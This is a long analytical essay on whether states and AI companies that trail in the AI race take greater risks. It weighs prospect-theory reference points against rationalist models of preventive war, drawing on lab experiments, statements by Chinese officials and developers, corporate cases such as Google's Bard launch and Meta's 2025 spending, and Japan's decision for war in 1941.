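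German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon concludes that this preventive motive made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not produce the war by itself. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War, although the models of Fearon and Powell predict that a rising state will wait. By the logic of these models, a trailing AI power that expects to catch up has no preventive motive, however far behind it is.

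### When only first place counts

A trailing power may also take risks because coming a close second is worth no more than coming a distant one. Suppose the leader's result is fixed, and the trailing power's result follows a bell curve centred a distance d below it, with standard deviation s. The trailing power's chance of finishing ahead is:

1 − Φ(d/s)

Φ(z) is the probability that a result falls less than z standard deviations above the average. The table shows how a wider spread affects a power that is behind, level or ahead.

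| Average position | Chance of finishing first, s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind by 2 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ahead by 2 | 98% | 84% | 69% |

Doubling the spread of outcomes helps a trailing company as much as halving the gap. A company that is 2 behind could switch to a method that leaves it 4 behind on average but doubles the spread, without reducing its chance of winning. An untested approach that usually fails can therefore be the sensible choice. The leader benefits from a smaller spread, so it takes fewer risks than the follower even though both want only to win.

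The calculation is better at explaining how a power would race than why it would turn down a guaranteed share. If first place is worth 80 and second place nothing, widening the spread from 1 to 2 raises the value of racing from about 2 to about 13, still far below a guaranteed 40. On these assumptions, a power that is behind always has less than a 50% chance of winning, so if it cares only about its average payoff, it will prefer a 40 it can trust to a race for 80. To explain a refusal, the rationalist has to return to the commitment problem and say that the power does not trust the offer.

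AI competition may not be winner-take-all either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that description of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Even if the first developer's AGI did what it intended, the developer would not be secure, because it would still face other catastrophic risks, such as misuse. Fearon adds that a wider spread of possible outcomes can discourage fighting. If states care above all about survival, a military technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely makes war less appealing.

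### Gambling near ruin

In the variance calculation, the power chooses once. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies an agent that holds a stock of points and repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky move. If the stock runs out, the agent receives a penalty and the game ends. The agent maximises its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and has no aversion to risk or to losses.

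In one growing environment, the safe move adds 1 point. The risky move adds 24 with a 65% chance and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent still plays safe when its stock is below 30, because a single loss would ruin it. In a declining environment, the safe move loses 16 points, while the risky one adds 30 with a 40% chance and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The agent gambles when it is within 16 points of ruin, because the safe move would ruin it immediately. Chen calls this the hail Mary effect and found it in all 69 declining environments tested.

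The agent is cautious in growth and bold in decline, which resembles the reflection effect, although the agent has no reference point. Chen also reproduces something like loss aversion. Far from ruin in the growing environment, a loss on the risky move lowers the agent's future prospects about 2.23 times as much as a win raises them, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25. But the match depends on the numbers chosen. With wins and losses of equal size, the ratio goes from 1.55 to 4.34 as the chance of winning rises from 55% to 80%.

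Chen claims only that the threat of ruin is enough to produce these patterns, not that it explains how people behave. It could hardly explain the choices of the students Tversky and Kahneman tested, who faced no ruin and still changed their trade-offs when the experimenters added $70 to every outcome. But Chen's account is still useful for predicting what AI companies will do. A trailing laboratory that is growing should protect what it has, while one that is running out of money should gamble, even if both are equally far behind the leader.

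### Threats and reassurance between states

The literature on AI and war relies mainly on the preventive motive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state that sees a rival about to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a state would fear for its survival whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. Even the pursuit of a breakthrough, they write, could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes". They expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects and argue that these threats can deter any bid for dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument does not depend on whether the trailing state was once level with the leader or ever hoped to be.

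Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides this argument into three steps and puts odds on each:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence
- a 60% chance that China would then act and delay American development by at least six months
- a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war

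Multiplying these figures gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, but they show how much has to go right for the deterrent to work. Delaney thinks the United States would struggle to bind itself in advance, since ordinary international pressure would no longer restrain it once it was dominant. China might still hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up quickly.

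Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power far enough to justify a preventive war. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block a nuclear attack. If he is right, such a war would remain too destructive to pass Powell's test. Covert sabotage would destroy much less, so a smaller shift in power could justify it, unless the victim escalated. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A mistaken fear that a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike could provoke an attack.

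Other critics of sabotage threats would rather reduce the preventive motive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience to attack. He argues that nobody could identify the moment that justified an attack, so a standing threat would keep both sides constantly suspicious. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, each shifting power too little to be worth a war. This argument has become weaker since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, because faster progress makes each step larger. But Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If so, Beijing's preventive motive is currently weak.

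*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a leader could make its assurances believable. A promise that the United States makes while other states can still constrain it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't, and its leaders and their aims may change in the meantime. But the promise need not be perfect, because a rival may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get one. Reassurance then only has to reduce the remaining fear enough to make an attack unattractive. Fearon notes that a rising state can also transfer some of the sources of its new strength. Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a similar proposal for AI in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, because they think a preventive attack may be the trailing side's "last hope".

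### Racing toward a shared catastrophe

A company can also race at great risk without planning to stop anyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out, so the firm may as well try to win.

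In a simplified example, AGI is coming whether or not a trailing firm races, and it carries a 40% risk of a catastrophe that lowers every firm's payoff by 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 50. Even certain victory is worth −10 on average, but staying out is worth −40, and racing with a 10% chance of victory is worth −37 before the cost of racing. If the loss from the catastrophe were 1,000 instead, the last two figures would be −400 and −397, so racing would still be better by 3. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion in a formal model, where the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

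The cost of a catastrophe cancels out only if the firm's own entry leaves the risk unchanged. If its entry raised the risk from 40% to 41%, racing would still be slightly better when a catastrophe cost 100, but staying out would be better at a cost of 1,000. A trailing firm that believes it adds nothing to the danger will therefore race in some cases where a firm that feels partly responsible might not. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation, so the size of the catastrophe matters in some models.

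### Separating the two explanations

If a trailing power takes more risk when its rival speeds up, either a reference-point account or a rational account could explain it. The power may be judging itself against the rival's trajectory, or it may be using that trajectory to estimate how weak it will be next year. The AI race experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because Unsafe play often had the higher payoff. Both accounts predict that risk-taking changes with payoffs and odds, but reference-point accounts predict that it also changes when the comparison changes and the payoffs and odds stay the same.

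The lottery experiment in Bonn met this standard, because the other man's €8 or €2 had no effect on the lotteries available. Government decisions rarely meet it. The new American chip rule took access away from Chinese companies, but it also reduced their chances of catching up, so either account could explain a gamble that followed it. A better test would compare two firms with similar resources and prospects, only one of which used to lead. Another would examine a target date that drew near while forecasts of the balance of power stayed the same. Researchers would still have to check whether officials stood to lose their jobs by missing the target, because Powell shows that a governing faction may rationally choose a war that is bad for the country if victory would help it stay in power.

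Rationalists can also explain almost any gamble by supposing that the power cared enormously about first place or distrusted every promise, which gives them some of the freedom that Baillon and colleagues object to in prospect theory. To test their account fairly, they would have to estimate that concern and distrust before the power chose. Suppose a power fully trusted an offer of 40 and still preferred a 40% chance of 80. With a reference point of 80 and Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, prospect theory predicts that choice. A rationalist would need independent evidence that 40 was worth less than two-fifths as much as 80 to that power, for example because a country with only 40 could not defend itself.

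## What trailing AI states and firms compare themselves with

Prospect theory requires independent evidence as much as the rationalist account does. An analyst who says that a power's reference point is 80 has to know this before the power chooses. There is little such evidence for governments and AI companies, so it helps to start with laboratory experiments. Baillon and colleagues ran the best test of which reference points people adopt when nobody suggests one.

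### Six rules and 139 people in Moldova

The subjects were students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova, 22 years old on average. Each made 70 choices between two options, which had between one and four possible payoffs. Each had a one-in-three chance of playing out one of these choices for real money. Those who did earned 330 lei on average, more than half an average week's salary, and two won about a full week's salary.

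The researchers specified six rules a person might use to set a reference point. They then estimated which rule each subject used, along with the subject's loss aversion, diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting. The table applies the rules to a choice between option A, a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, and option B, a 25% chance of 75 and otherwise 25.

| Rule | Reference point | In the example | Estimated use |
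|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | What the person already has | 0 | 30% |
| Security level (MaxMin) | The best of the options' worst payoffs | 25 | 30% |
| Prospect itself | All of an option's own payoffs, weighted by their chances | 100 or 0 for A, 75 or 25 for B | 20% |
| MinMax | The worst of the options' best payoffs | 75 | 10% |
| Expected value | An option's own average | 50 for A, 37.5 for B | 6% |
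| Most likely payoff | The payoff with the highest probability | 25 | 1% |

Under the "prospect itself" rule, which follows Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person who takes option A has a 25% chance of feeling a gain of 100, a 25% chance of feeling a loss of 100, and a 50% chance of feeling neither.

Each of the three largest shares has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the gap between 30% and 20% is fairly uncertain. The gap also depends on the model. When the researchers removed probability weighting from the two rules that rely on expectations, the share for the prospect itself fell to 10% and the share for the security level rose to 44%. The status quo and the security level remained the two leading rules, together describing 60–75% of subjects. Subjects' answers were fairly noisy, matching only 69% of the time when the same question was asked twice, and the model predicted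 choices that were not used to fit it about equally well.

In the earlier example, a power that holds 10 chooses between a guaranteed 40 and a 48% chance of 80. The offer's worst, best and most likely payoffs are all 40, so the security level, MinMax and most likely payoff rules all put the reference point at 40. The status quo rule puts it at 10, and the expected value rule puts it at 40 for the offer and 38.4 for the gamble. None of the six rules puts it firmly at 50 or 80. With Tversky and Kahneman's value function, the offer is the better option under all six rules.

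Some subjects might still have gambled. Those who used MinMax had a median loss-aversion multiplier of 0.5, so they gave gains twice as much weight as losses. With that multiplier and a reference point of 40, the gamble is worth 5.7 and the offer is worth nothing. The subjects most inclined to gamble would therefore have been optimists who cared little about losing, rather than people who felt they had already lost.

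Nobody in Baillon and colleagues' experiment had lost anything. Every payoff was positive, no subject had a history of better results, and no subject saw what anyone else received. The researchers tested only rules that need just payoffs and probabilities, and they say they did not test goals, aspirations or reference points based on earlier choices. The experiment therefore did not test past parity or a rival's trajectory. The result is a reason to start with what a power holds and what it can be sure of getting, and to ask for evidence before assuming a higher reference point, but it can't rule out higher ones.

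### Finding a real actor's reference point

Nobody can test a government on 70 choices. It decides once about a race or an offer, in circumstances that will not recur, so an analyst is tempted to infer from the gamble alone that the government saw its position as a loss.

An analyst should establish the reference point from documents that predate the choice being studied, such as budgets, internal forecasts, board papers and dated targets. Suppose a company's board approves a plan in January to match the leader by June, falls short, and approves a hazardous project in July. The January plan is evidence of what the board expected. An August interview in which the chief executive recalls that the company had always meant to lead is much weaker evidence, because by then the executive has a decision to defend. The analyst should also define in advance what would count as a gamble, and include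 cases where a power fell below its reference point and did nothing unusual.

Private statements are better evidence of what an organisation compares itself with than public ones, which are often meant to help in a negotiation or a request for money. A comparison is more likely to be sincere if it appears both in a speech to investors and in the minutes of a closed meeting. Where the minutes are secret, how an organisation pays and promotes people is a fair substitute. A laboratory that ties bonuses to its place in a ranking compares itself with rivals, even if its press releases are about something else.

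Events that change one comparison but not the others can also help show which one a firm uses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, shortly after its release. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports. The model had not become any worse, so a manager who compared Moonshot with its own position in July would have seen no loss of capability, while one who compared it with its rivals would have seen it fall behind. Moonshot's internal plans are not public, but if they became riskier in those weeks while its chips and money stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the firm used its rivals' trajectory as its reference point, although a loss of customers could also explain the change.

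### How far behind is China?

Identifying which reference level Chinese leaders use requires first knowing what they are measuring. In late 2026, estimates of China's gap with the United States ranged from almost zero to almost total.

The smallest figure is the 3% gap in model performance that China Daily reported. It comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at about 15% early in the year and 9% in May. The lag of up to nine months in Ahmed's warning is close to the estimate of the essayist Dan Wang, who wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States leads by six to nine months and has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio of computing capacity at nine to one.

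Narrower tests produce different results again. In July, British and American government security institutes assessed how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the assessment, which included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

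The table shows each gap as China's share of the two countries' combined total. The lag in months is converted to a share by assuming that capability doubles every six months.

| Measure | Reported gap | China's share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance | About 3% | 49% |
| Cyberattack tests | 32.2% against 76.2% | 30% |
| Time | Up to nine months | 26% |
| Computing power | 1 to 7, or 1 to 9 | 10–13% |

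The conversion is crude, since test scores don't add up the way chips do. A small difference in scores can also mean a large difference in reliability. If the best American model got 97% of questions right and the best Chinese model 94%, the relative gap would be about 3%, but the Chinese model would be wrong twice as often.

Still, arguments about reference points tend to miss that this spread can make the same offer look like a gain or a loss. Suppose someone offers China a guaranteed 40% of the combined total. A leader who measures by model performance would put China's current share at 49% and see the offer as a loss, while one who measures by computing power would put it at about 10% and see the offer as a fourfold increase. Both compare the offer with the status quo, so an analyst could be certain that Beijing does the same and still not know whether it would see the offer as a gain.

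Parrack argues that computing power is the measure that counts. More of it means more AI researchers, more parallel experiments, and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military. If that is right, a country with nearly equal models but a tenth of the computing power is weaker than its test scores suggest. Kyle Chan made a similar comparison of spending in testimony to a House committee. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, four to five times Alibaba's yearly rate.

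Estimates of the American lead have also changed quickly. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put it at three years or more in late 2022. The lead shrank to months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and for a few days in July 2026 it seemed to be only weeks. By November, people were talking about nine months. Someone who formed an expectation in July would have had a very different reference point from someone who did so in November.

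Chow writes that Washington has "fixated on the gap" for years. Much of the evidence that China trails comes from American institutions that track the gap for American readers, so it is easy to mistake their measure for China's own. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways as well, partly because of the limits they work under and partly because of what Beijing wants. China's AI adoption targets, which have set dates, fit that description.

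### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials seldom say in public that their country is behind. A recent example is 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical problems of governing AI worldwide that appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan divides the world into a few developed countries and many developing ones. Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan writes that developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of AI venture capital, while most developing countries remain effectively outside AI's development. Qing Yuan presents China as a country that responds to the needs of the Global South and has helped found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but doesn't mention how China ranks against the United States.

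Qing Yuan comes closest to complaining about a loss in a passage on "certain countries" that have imposed round after round of export controls and artificially split the industry's supply chain. This fits the status quo as a reference point, because the grievance is that someone took something away. Qing Yuan also calls for help to poorer countries so that AI does not create a new historical injustice. The phrase recalls the language of national humiliation, but it refers to a possible future injustice against other countries.

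This is rhetoric, aimed mostly at foreign governments whose support China wants. An official who privately measured China against the American leaders in AI would have good reason not to say so, so the absence of that comparison is only weak evidence that officials don't make it. In 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to face up to the gap in core technologies. That is somewhat better evidence that leaders do pay attention to the gap, because he was speaking to insiders, but official media published the instruction, so it also had a public purpose.

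Writing for readers at home can be more confident. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) republished a Chinese magazine's September 2026 translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report estimates that Chinese systems are 3 to 12 months behind. The magazine's introduction nevertheless calls China one of the world's leaders in AI, presents the report as the work of hawks who want to hold China down, and warns that the report's account does not represent objective fact. A reader who accepted this would see China as a leading power under attack, with no lag to make up.

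Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has expressed a different worry, about what American models could do to China. In a September article, he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of systems that could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, ABC News reports. That threat would alarm even a country that had never wanted to lead in AI, so Chen's worry supports the preventive motive at least as well as it supports any reference point.

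### What Chinese developers have said

The people who build China's models talk about their American rivals much more openly. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) held in Beijing on January 10, 2026, where researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking companies like OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. He meant leapfrogging them through fundamental breakthroughs, according to Business Today (2026), and OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US* reports that he considered even this figure "highly optimistic". Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap might be growing. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*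 reports that executives at the summit blamed a shortage of computing power, with American infrastructure 10 to 100 times the size of China's.

Lin's 20% estimate bears directly on expected standing. In the earlier Kőszegi-Rabin example, a power with a 30% hope of reaching 80 required a 61% chance of winning, down from 67%. With a 20% hope, it would require 62.5%. So if Chinese leaders shared Lin's expectations, they would be nearly as cautious as people who had never hoped for first place. This calculation takes a large step by treating one engineer's estimate for companies as a government's forecast for the country.

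Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites a technology analyst who suggested that the speakers were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips. A laboratory that wants chips has an interest in exaggerating its lag. But Zhipu had listed its shares only days earlier, and a founder does not usually tell new shareholders that competitors are increasing their lead, so Tang's warning is a little more believable than Lin's odds. By October others were more optimistic. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research, told China Daily that a gap of two to three years before DeepSeek had shrunk to two to three months.

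The American researcher Nathan Lambert visited several of these laboratories in April 2026 and described them in an interview, 虎嗅网's *美国AI研究员的中国之旅* (2026). He found widespread anxiety about computing power. Most teams trained their models on Nvidia chips, could use Huawei chips only to run finished models, and had too little capacity to try many new designs. He called the laboratories efficient fast followers. He also noticed that large Chinese internet companies wanted to own the whole technology rather than pay for access to someone else's model.

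Lambert's account is more useful than a conference speech because engineers were showing a colleague how they worked, although they knew he would write about it. It suggests that they measure themselves against the American frontier, which they aim to follow quickly, and compare the chips they have with the chips they need. The chip shortage is their daily worry, and they would feel it even if they never looked at a ranking. Neither comparison is evidence of what the Politburo thinks, and no public record shows a Chinese leader citing a lost or missed position in private before choosing a risky AI policy.

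### Europe

European leaders acknowledge that Europe trails the United States and China in AI. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), and Europe shared the rest with China, the Gulf states and other countries. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which the European Commission published in September 2024, compares Europe with the United States throughout. According to the report, American developers had produced about 70% of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products, since 2017.

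At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen rejected the idea that Europe was late and said that global leadership was still up for grabs. She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. That November, the Commission proposed postponing some of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, in part because the technical standards were not ready. The EU, a trailing power, openly compares itself with a rival and has so far responded by planning to spend more and regulate later. Postponing the rules adds some risk, but not enough to call it a gamble. Von der Leyen was also addressing investors, so her optimism is limited evidence of what she expected.

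### Google after ChatGPT

Companies leave a better trail than governments. They publish forecasts, their memos leak, and what they risk has a price.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a comparable chatbot model, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public. CNBC reported that employees asked at a staff meeting that December whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, answered that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. Prospect theory predicts this caution in someone who compares outcomes with what they already have.

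Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. In January 2023 the newspaper described a presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to review new products faster. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February. A promotional example contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that a manager had overruled staff who judged Bard unready. The manager replied that she had told senior leaders about the risks and that they had approved a limited experimental launch.

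This is the clearest case of a trailing firm racing with less care, and the documents predate the release. They suggest that Google's reference point was the status quo. Search and related advertising brought in $162 billion in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue, and Google was alarmed about losing it. In December, when Dean gave his answer, Google seems to have thought caution would protect the search business. By the January presentation, it seems to have concluded that delay would probably lose it. Prospect theory predicts that people will take risks when they face a likely loss. But a manager with no aversion to losses would also have hurried to defend $162 billion.

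There is less evidence from that winter that Google compared itself with its earlier lead in research. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in December 2025 that the company had "messed up" by investing too little after its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. He may well have thought so in 2022, but a remark made three years later doesn't establish that he did.

### Meta in 2025

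Meta is the closest to a textbook case of expected standing as a reference point, because it had both an expectation and a goal on record before the result. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter predicting that Meta's Llama models would become "the most advanced in the industry" starting in 2025. In January 2025 he told investors that the goal for Llama 4 was to lead.

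Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception and delayed its largest version. In June the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a firm that supplies training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence laboratory. The press reported pay offers of $100 million or more to individual researchers. In September Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk.

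The order of events fits the theory, since Meta set a target, missed it, and then spent heavily trying to reach it. But Meta had already told investors in January, while it still expected to lead, that it would make capital investments of $60–65 billion in 2025, so most of the spending did not follow from a disappointment. Zuckerberg also defended the risk by citing the size of the potential gain and the disadvantage of arriving late, which is the rationalist's argument. The shortfall explains the June purchase better than it explains the rest of the spending, but even that purchase came to less than a tenth of Meta's annual revenue, so the company was never risking its survival. Meta's newer models had overtaken Kimi K3 in the rankings by September 2026, but that is weak evidence that the bet was reasonable when Zuckerberg made it.

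### OpenAI's "code red"

In early December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. Altman explicitly compared OpenAI with its rival, but he was addressing employees rather than the public, and the memo quickly leaked. A November memo had already warned employees of a rough period because of Google's progress.

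OpenAI's response was mostly cautious. It postponed advertising, shopping and health assistants, and a personal briefing service, and moved staff to ChatGPT, which already had about 800 million weekly users. The riskiest step was the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had turned down some employees' requests for more time to improve the model, while OpenAI said it had been preparing the release for months. Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt the company less than he had feared.

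OpenAI made its biggest known bet before the alarm, when most people regarded it as the leader. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments to computing infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, far beyond its revenue at the time. An analyst who inferred a sense of loss from large risks would have placed OpenAI in the loss domain while it was ahead.

### Missing a schedule, or leaving the race

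Z.ai's reference point in late 2026 is its own release schedule. The Business Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that the company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. American safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a better one, helped delay it, and the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing one, which was a cheaper way to deliver something after missing its target. Z.ai says a new design lets this model match others about three to four times its size. Nothing public shows whether the company is also trying something more hazardous.

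These companies are all documented because someone raised an alarm or missed a deadline that reporters knew about. Firms that fall behind quietly get less attention but should also be counted. Apple postponed its improved Siri assistant in March 2025 and spent far less on AI infrastructure than its Silicon Valley neighbours. In January 2026 it announced that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Judged by AI rankings, Apple had accepted defeat, but a company that measures itself by phone sales had little reason to see it that way.

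## Whether seeing a loss leads to gambles or to caution

Even an analyst who knew a trailing power's reference point would have to predict how it would respond to a loss. Google rushed out a chatbot when its search business looked threatened, while OpenAI mostly postponed side projects when Google caught up. Prospect theory predicts gambling when a loss is likely and the gamble offers little above the reference point, but some research on organisations predicts retreat instead.

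### Voters, and a test in 19 countries

In *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, Quattrone and Tversky (1988) extended prospect theory from money to politics by asking people to choose between candidates and between referendum proposals. Respondents were cautious when choosing between gains, took risks when choosing between losses, and were more sensitive to losses than to gains. This pattern is consistent with incumbents having an advantage in normal times, and it suggests that challengers may have one in bad times, when voters are more willing to try something uncertain.

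The reference point could be how other countries are doing. According to Wikisum, an archive of student notes, Quattrone and Tversky argue that voters in a stagnant economy will keep a safe incumbent if comparable countries are doing worse, but may prefer a risky challenger if those countries are doing better. Their respondents were Stanford and Berkeley undergraduates answering hypothetical questions, so they lost nothing if the risky candidate's policy failed.

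*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) provides the best evidence that the basic pattern is real. Ruggeri and colleagues gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, including 259 in mainland China and 243 in the United States, and changed only the currencies and sums. With all the countries pooled, 16 of the 17 problems produced the original result. Within individual countries, 247 of 304 effects (81%) were statistically significant in the original direction.

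The rate varied from 69% to 94% between countries but from 15% to 100% between problems, so it depended more on the problem than on the country. Age, sex and other personal characteristics did not consistently predict the answers. However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979, which suggests that Tversky and Kahneman's curves may exaggerate how strongly a typical person reacts. The replication also kept the original design, in which the wording of each problem sets the reference point, whereas leaders can argue for months about what counts as a loss.

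### Japan in 1941

By July 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and was buying most of its oil from the United States. When Japan moved troops into southern French Indochina, Washington froze Japanese assets and cut off the oil. The embargo took the government and the military command completely by surprise, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, part of a series that former Japanese officers wrote for the American occupation authorities. On 29 July Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the Planning Board, warned that unless Japan acted it would be left without resources or a means of defending itself.

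In the conferences that followed, Japan's leaders compared their position with several reference points, including their own recent strength and their rival's expected strength. In his *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* on 6 September, Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that Japan was using up its oil "day by day". He also expected American forces to become difficult to oppose by the second half of 1942.

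Japan's leaders also compared their position with what Japan had won in China. According to JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical documents, the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, and his foreign minister raised the possibility of withdrawing troops from China on 12 October, and the war minister, Hideki Tojo, strongly opposed it. Minutes in *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, another work in the officers' series, record that the ministers agreed any settlement must leave the "fruits" of the China war untouched. They had come to regard conquests less than five years old as Japan's own, which fits Levy's point that people adapt quickly to gains.

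Japan's leaders did consider a lower reference point. After Tojo replaced Konoe in October 1941, the new cabinet asked how Japan's position under the American terms would compare with its position before the China war. By that standard, leaving China would have been much less of a loss. But army notes of the discussion record that everyone except the new foreign minister thought accepting the terms in full would make Japan a third-rate country.

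Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, analysed transcripts of these deliberations. They found that the riskiness of a recommendation varied systematically with the reference point behind it, and concluded that the group saw war as a way to avoid otherwise certain losses. Such evidence is rare because it links reference points to the advice given during deliberations. It can't fully establish whether the reference point or the preference for war came first, since someone who already wanted war had good reason to describe peace as a certain loss.

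Even Japan's leaders thought the odds were poor. Nagano thought Japan could win an early fleet battle, but he said it could not invade the United States or break its will to fight, and that Japan least wanted a long war. In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, Tojo recalled telling former prime ministers on 29 November that the government had no definite plan for ending the war.

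A loss frame alone does not easily explain a gamble this bad. Suppose war gave Japan a 10% chance of keeping everything it regarded as its own and a 90% chance of losing all of it. On Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a government that saw its options as losses would fight only to avoid a certain loss of more than about 75% of the total. A government that compared only average losses would fight only to avoid a certain loss of more than 90%. The American terms required Japan to leave China and Indochina but let it keep its home islands, Korea and Taiwan. To prefer war at such odds, Japan's leaders had to believe that conceding would lead to much larger losses.

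On 14 October, Tojo told the cabinet that giving way in China would endanger Manchuria and then Korea. Rationalists would call this a commitment problem, because a stronger United States could always make new demands. They can also point to *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution..."*, the findings of a review in late October. The foreign-policy part of the review favoured waiting until March 1942, when Germany would be putting more pressure on Britain and the Soviet Union. The military part found that the balance of strength would keep moving against Japan and that a March offensive would be impossible. The review therefore set early December as the latest date for war. Monteiro and Debs count Japan as a rising power, which it was over decades, but its commanders were considering how the balance would change over the next few months.

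The preventive motive explains the timing of Japan's attack better than the decision to attack. Japan was weakening quickly because of an embargo it could probably have ended by leaving China. In October, one of the cabinet's three options was to keep negotiating and endure even if the talks failed. The leaders' attachment to what they had won in China helps explain why they refused to leave, and the forecast of American strength explains why they then hurried.

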